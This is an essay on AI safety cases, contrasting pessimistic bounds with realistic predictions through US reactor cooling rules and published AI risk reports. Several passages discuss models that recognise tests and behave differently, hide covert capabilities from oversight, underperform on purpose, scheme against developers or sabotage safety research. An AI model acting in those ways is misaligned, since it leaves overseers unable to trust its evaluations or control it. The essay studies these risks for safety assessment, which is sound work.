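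To find out whether bounds or predictions fail more often, developers would have to record one of each for the same system before release. Independent reviewers would label random samples of the system's real use over several months, including periods with new users, new settings and known attacks. They would count how often the bound and the prediction were wrong, and measure how long the checks took to detect each failure. If the checks regularly caught broken bounds before any harm occurred, and caught wrong predictions less reliably, that would be strong evidence for bounding. If the checks missed most broken bounds and only the reviewers' labels revealed them, developers would have little reason to base a safety case on a bound rather than on a well-tested prediction that relied on the same data.

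## How safety cases in practice combine bounds and predictions

Nuclear engineers have something close to that comparison, because since 1988 US rules have let a reactor's owner answer the same safety question with either a deliberately pessimistic calculation or a realistic one.

### Two ways to calculate one temperature

In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks and the reactor loses the water that cools its core. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel. The emergency cooling system has to remove that heat before the cladding, the metal tubes around the fuel, exceeds 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C). The owner can't test this by breaking a pipe in a working reactor, so it has to calculate the temperature.

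*Appendix K to Part 50*, in the US federal regulations (eCFR), sets out the older method, which uses pessimistic assumptions in the steps of the calculation. For example, the engineer must assume 20% more decay heat than an older industry standard gives. This was a sensible way to get an upper limit in 1974, when engineers knew little about how well emergency cooling would work.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) added the second method in a final rule in the Federal Register (1988). Engineers may calculate what would realistically happen if they also estimate the uncertainty and show a high probability of staying within the limit. The NRC accepts the 95th percentile for this, so a single best guess isn't enough. These invented figures show how the two methods can differ:

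| | Appendix K | Realistic method |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess | Not required | 1,400 °F |
| Figure to compare with 2,200 °F | 2,150 °F | 1,700 °F (95th percentile) |
| The same figure with the reactor at 5% more power | 2,230 °F, fails | 1,760 °F, passes |

The realistic method gives a prediction with an upper limit. In one accident in 20, the temperature could exceed 1,700 °F, though not necessarily 2,200 °F. The NRC could tolerate this partly because large pipe breaks are very rare. It thought the choice of method had little effect on the risk to the public.

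### Why the NRC changed the rule

By 1988, research had shown that real temperatures would be much lower than the Appendix K figures. The NRC gave two main reasons for acting on this research. The rule was needlessly restricting some reactors, which made electricity more expensive. It could also make plants worse, because engineers were designing cooling systems and operating procedures using a pessimistic calculation that didn't describe how an accident would actually happen.

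One commenter objected that the change was only meant to save money and that there is nothing wrong with large safety margins. The NRC replied that margins exist to cover uncertainty and should shrink as the uncertainty does, and that money spent on an unnecessary margin could improve safety elsewhere. That is a good answer if the research is right.

Most evaluations still used the old method a decade later, according to the NRC (1999). In the 1987 public consultation, several commenters had already pointed out that some owners would gain nothing from a new analysis. An owner whose loose bound is already below the limit has little reason to pay for a tighter answer.

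The evidence that the Appendix K calculation was a safe bound also came partly from predictions. One of its permitted formulas, the Dougall-Rohsenow correlation, turned out to overestimate how well the fuel sheds heat under some conditions, which is an error in the dangerous direction. The NRC removed it from the list of permitted formulas but let owners keep it in already approved models, because comparisons with the NRC's own realistic computer programs showed that those models were still very pessimistic overall.

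### What the NRC had that AI regulators lack

The realistic method depended on decades of experiments. Engineers tested emergency cooling in small vessels and then began full-scale tests, the first of which showed more margin than the small tests had suggested. Even so, the NRC conceded that nobody could calculate the probability with full mathematical rigor. Some reviewers also doubted that anyone could demonstrate the NRC's own method for estimating the uncertainty in every type of accident. The NRC required owners to state their simplifying assumptions so that it could judge them.

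The NRC also ran its own calculations with its own programs, which it had found over 20 years to be the best way to check an owner's work. It required owners to report errors in either direction. Suppose one correction raises the calculated temperature by 40 °F and another lowers it by 30 °F. The net change is only 10 °F, but the NRC adds the sizes to get 70 °F, because large errors are a reason to distrust the model even if they cancel. Any total above 50 °F requires a report within 30 days.

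AI developers have little of the science that supports reactor safety analysis. They have no equation for how a frontier model will behave, and no agreed quantity like cladding temperature that an inspector could use to judge how close the system is to disaster. Tests on a small model may not carry over to a large one, and developers replace their models long before anyone could do 20 years of experiments on them. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently, which a reactor can't do. But developers could adopt the reporting rule right away, since it requires no physics.

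### Hard requirements and risk estimates in other industries

Nuclear regulators also combine the two kinds of argument, using each for different questions. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared five industries in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* and found that each uses both deterministic guarantees and probabilistic assessment. In a deterministic analysis, analysts take a short list of severe accidents, make pessimistic assumptions and check whether the system passes. In a probabilistic one, they try to list everything that could go wrong and estimate how likely and harmful each sequence of events would be.

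A nuclear plant must survive each accident on a set list, even if a safety system fails at the same time. Analysts also model thousands of other accident sequences to estimate how often the core would be damaged, how often radiation would escape and how it would affect people nearby. This second analysis became much more important after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, in which equipment failures and human errors compounded each other. The first kind, called deterministic analysis, had struggled to predict that sort of accident because its guarantee covers only the accidents on the list.

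Aviation also combines bounds and predictions. An airliner must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. For many other hazards, international guidance uses a grid of likelihood and severity. Touzet and colleagues report the same combination in cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. Cybersecurity is probably the closest to AI, since it has intelligent attackers, rapid change and very little data on how often attacks happen or what they cost.

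The comparison doesn't measure how much each half contributed to safety. But in the nuclear and aviation examples, the guarantee covers something engineers designed and understand, such as a pump or an engine. Touzet and colleagues want the same combination for AI, with hard guarantees against the worst outcomes and estimates for the rest. They acknowledge that current models are too opaque for strong guarantees and call for research into AI that is easier to verify.

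They also warn against letting a safety case replace a risk model. They cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who argues that people writing a safety case tend to look for evidence that the system is safe, and should instead try to show that it is unsafe.

### What Anthropic's risk reports rest on

The closest things to published safety cases for frontier models are risk reports. In a pilot for Anthropic, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of its models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of February then covered the whole company and four kinds of risk. Its summary gives each verdict in words, with no probabilities:

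| Risk | Verdict | What it mainly rests on |
|---|---|---|
| A model sabotages the organisation using it | Very low but not negligible | A prediction from earlier models and alignment tests, plus a judgement that the model can't deceive well enough to invalidate them |
| AI automates research and development | Very low | A judgement that the model isn't capable enough |
| People use AI to make known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | A prediction that filters and other safeguards will work |
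| People use AI to make novel weapons of this kind | Low, with substantial uncertainty | A judgement that the model isn't capable enough |

*Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the evaluator METR, examines Anthropic's verdict on automated research, which is not a bound. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for Claude Opus 4.6, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%.

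Five people initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic asked those five to clarify what they meant, but apparently did not contact the others. Afterwards, 15 of the 16 employees had answered "below 50%" and one had never answered the question directly. These answers would fit a 49% chance even if every employee were perfectly calibrated, and few people would call that very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%".

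METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to show it. METR relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a whole field of research. Evidence from public use is useful, but a developer can't have it before release.

### Eight claims about misalignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August has a more explicit argument about misalignment, which means a model acting on goals its developers don't want. It makes eight claims, given here in shortened form:

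| Claim | What it mainly rests on |
|---|---|
| Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | A prediction from tests and monitoring |
| Expected harm from known misalignment is low | A prediction from the misbehaviour seen so far |
| Unknown, severe misalignment across most situations is very unlikely | A prediction from earlier models, training and alignment tests |
| Expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment in particular situations is low | Similar evidence, plus a judgement about what the model could pull off |
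| Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from known misalignment, or from unknown misalignment in particular situations | A prediction that monitoring will catch repeated attempts |
| Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from unknown misalignment across most situations | A judgement |
| The list of threats is sufficient | A judgement |
| Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | A judgement about how hard it is and who would try |

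"Covert capabilities" are abilities to evade oversight unnoticed. Several other claims depend on the first claim because they rest on the lack of observed misbehaviour as evidence that there is little of it. That evidence is much weaker if a model can hide what it does. Anthropic puts this possibility first in its list of limitations.

Anthropic's argument breaks the risk down into factors to be multiplied together, but Anthropic rates the factors in words. Suppose three factors are all "low". Their product is one in 1,000 if low means 10%, and one in a million if it means 1%. A reader can't tell which Anthropic has in mind, or check whether the resulting risk is acceptable.

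Some of the safeguards Anthropic lists could support bounds, such as sandboxes, which restrict what a model can reach. A proof that nothing gets out of a sandbox, like the one for the verified agent framework, would hold regardless of the model's goals. But the claims are only that the safeguards are "likely" to work.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 attributes the change to increased uncertainty. It is to Anthropic's credit that the incidents affected the rating, but without numbers, outsiders can't tell whether the estimate doubled or rose a hundredfold.

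The same report revealed a false premise in an earlier one. In February, Anthropic had listed real-time filters among its protections against biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, those filters were off for contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. The error came from a failure to check that ordinary software was switched on, not from the difficulty of modelling AI.

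Outside review is also much weaker than review by the NRC, which could recalculate the temperature itself. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. They expect future reviews to have different terms.

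### Arguing that a model isn't capable enough

Two of the four verdicts in February were inability arguments, a common type of argument that a model is safe because it can't do the dangerous thing. To show this, a developer needs an upper limit on the model's abilities, but a test gives a lower limit. If the model solves four problems out of ten, it can solve at least four, and somebody with better prompts or tools may get it to solve seven.

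*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that family of models, concludes that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The model did show some ability in all four areas tested. In machine-learning research, its average was below the human baseline, but its best attempts at two tasks beat the best solutions by human experts.

The threat determines whether the average or the best attempt matters. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task 2% of the time will probably fail a single test, but someone who runs it 100 times has an 87% chance of at least one success. If that person can recognise the success, the average is a poor measure of the danger.

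*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that current tests aren't sufficient to rule out a harmful capability, and that the worst behaviour testers find is usually only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. An inability argument therefore also needs the claim that nobody will get much more out of the model than the testers did. This is a prediction about other people's ingenuity, and a large sample of the developer's own tests doesn't establish it.

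In the full pilot report, Anthropic (2025) claims that the argument gives strong reassurance against harm that would take a long series of reliable, undetected actions, but less against harm from a single action. The arithmetic supports this, since a model that gets each step right 95% of the time has only a 0.6% chance of getting 100 steps right in a row. The reassurance weakens as models become more reliable. At 99.9% per step, the chance of completing all 100 is 90%.

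A model could also do badly on purpose. Barrett and colleagues note that if this is possible, every statement about the model's capability has an error that nobody can measure. The controls in their example safety case for a coding agent therefore don't depend on measuring capability. Checks apply to the code the agent produces, and the physical safeguards work however capable it is. But the case still assumes that people in the workspace behave as the rules expect.

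### Cheaper proofs

Engineers have mostly avoided formal proofs because they take so much work. ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is a bet that AI will change this. The original plan included £18 million for adapting AI systems to produce models and proofs. In November 2025, shortly before applications for that money closed, ARIA stopped the selection. Dalrymple, who ran the programme, thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select no teams. A dedicated team seemed much less valuable than before, because ordinary frontier models would probably soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

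Ammann explains in the new plan that by May 2026 the £18 million had gone to the programme's tools. These are meant to let large numbers of AI agents write models, specifications and proofs, and to help people check them. ARIA also cancelled a planned round of funding for physical applications as part of its move towards cybersecurity.

The programme's aim also changed for a political reason. It was meant to show that powerful AI could be useful behind a gatekeeper that releases only verified results, and so to build international support for deploying it that way. Ammann, who directs the programme, now considers a timely agreement less likely. ARIA also says on the programme's page that AI progress has falsified its hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available. The programme now aims to make society's software harder to attack.

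There are good precedents for software. HACMS, a US defence research programme, used verified components, including a small operating-system core called seL4. These withstood sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But writing the proofs for verified software has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system, and Ammann expects AI to improve this.

AI can help without being trustworthy because finding a proof is much harder than checking one. Finding the tank's ceiling of 0.75 took some thought, but one line of arithmetic confirms it. Similarly, an untrusted AI can search for months for a barrier certificate, and a small, trusted program can then accept or reject the result. According to Dalrymple, this check is also harder for an AI to game than ordinary software tests, since a proof has to cover every case.

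Checking a proof does not establish that it proves the right thing. Ammann acknowledges that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to understand and audit. Suppose a proof takes ten years of skilled work and the specification takes one. If AI reduces the proof to almost no work, the total falls from eleven years to about one, and further progress on proofs hardly reduces it. People still have to decide what counts as harm and confirm that the proof applies to the system in use, not a slightly different version.

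Easier proofs should make bounds much more common for payment software, firewalls and sandboxes, where developers can state exactly what must be proved. They help less with a chatbot that gives medical advice, mainly because that is hard to do there.

### Whether companies will make strong cases at all

Some AI safety researchers doubt that companies will produce high-assurance safety cases for very powerful AI, at least if it arrives within a few years. By "high-assurance" they mean that an outsider can audit the case and that it shows a very low risk of existential catastrophe, for example below 0.25% over the company's lifetime.

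One obstacle is security, since the company would have to protect the model's weights from the most capable governments. Another is scheming, where a model secretly works against its developers while appearing cooperative. Even if unusually favorable evidence left only a 3% chance that the model is scheming, the restrictions around the model would have to reduce the danger by another factor of 12 to reach 0.25%. The company would also have to show that the restrictions achieve this against a model that may be trying to defeat them.

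Competition makes this worse. A company that waited until its safety case was ready could fall years behind, and might reasonably think that less careful rivals would then lead. Consistent with this, *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

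One reply is that AI will do much of the safety research. This may well speed up the work, but the company would then need good evidence that the AI wasn't sabotaging it. Another is to accept a weaker case, such as one for a 5% risk. That is more achievable, though it still requires very good security. A company that would go ahead whatever the result is really doing a risk analysis, which can still be valuable. METR's public disagreement with the February report was specific and showed Anthropic how to improve the survey.

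A better reply is that nuclear safety cases never depended on voluntary effort. Reactor owners calculate cladding temperatures because US rules require it. Touzet and colleagues outline a similar arrangement for AI, in which developers must model the risks, independent experts audit the work, and a regulator compares the results with limits set in advance. This would reduce competitive pressure, at least among companies under the same regulator, but it wouldn't make the evidence easier to get.

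It would also require numbers. If a corrected calculation for a reactor exceeds the 2,200 °F limit, the owner has to act immediately, and the NRC can restrict the reactor's operation. A regulator can't respond in the same way to a change in risk from "very low" to "low" until someone defines those terms.
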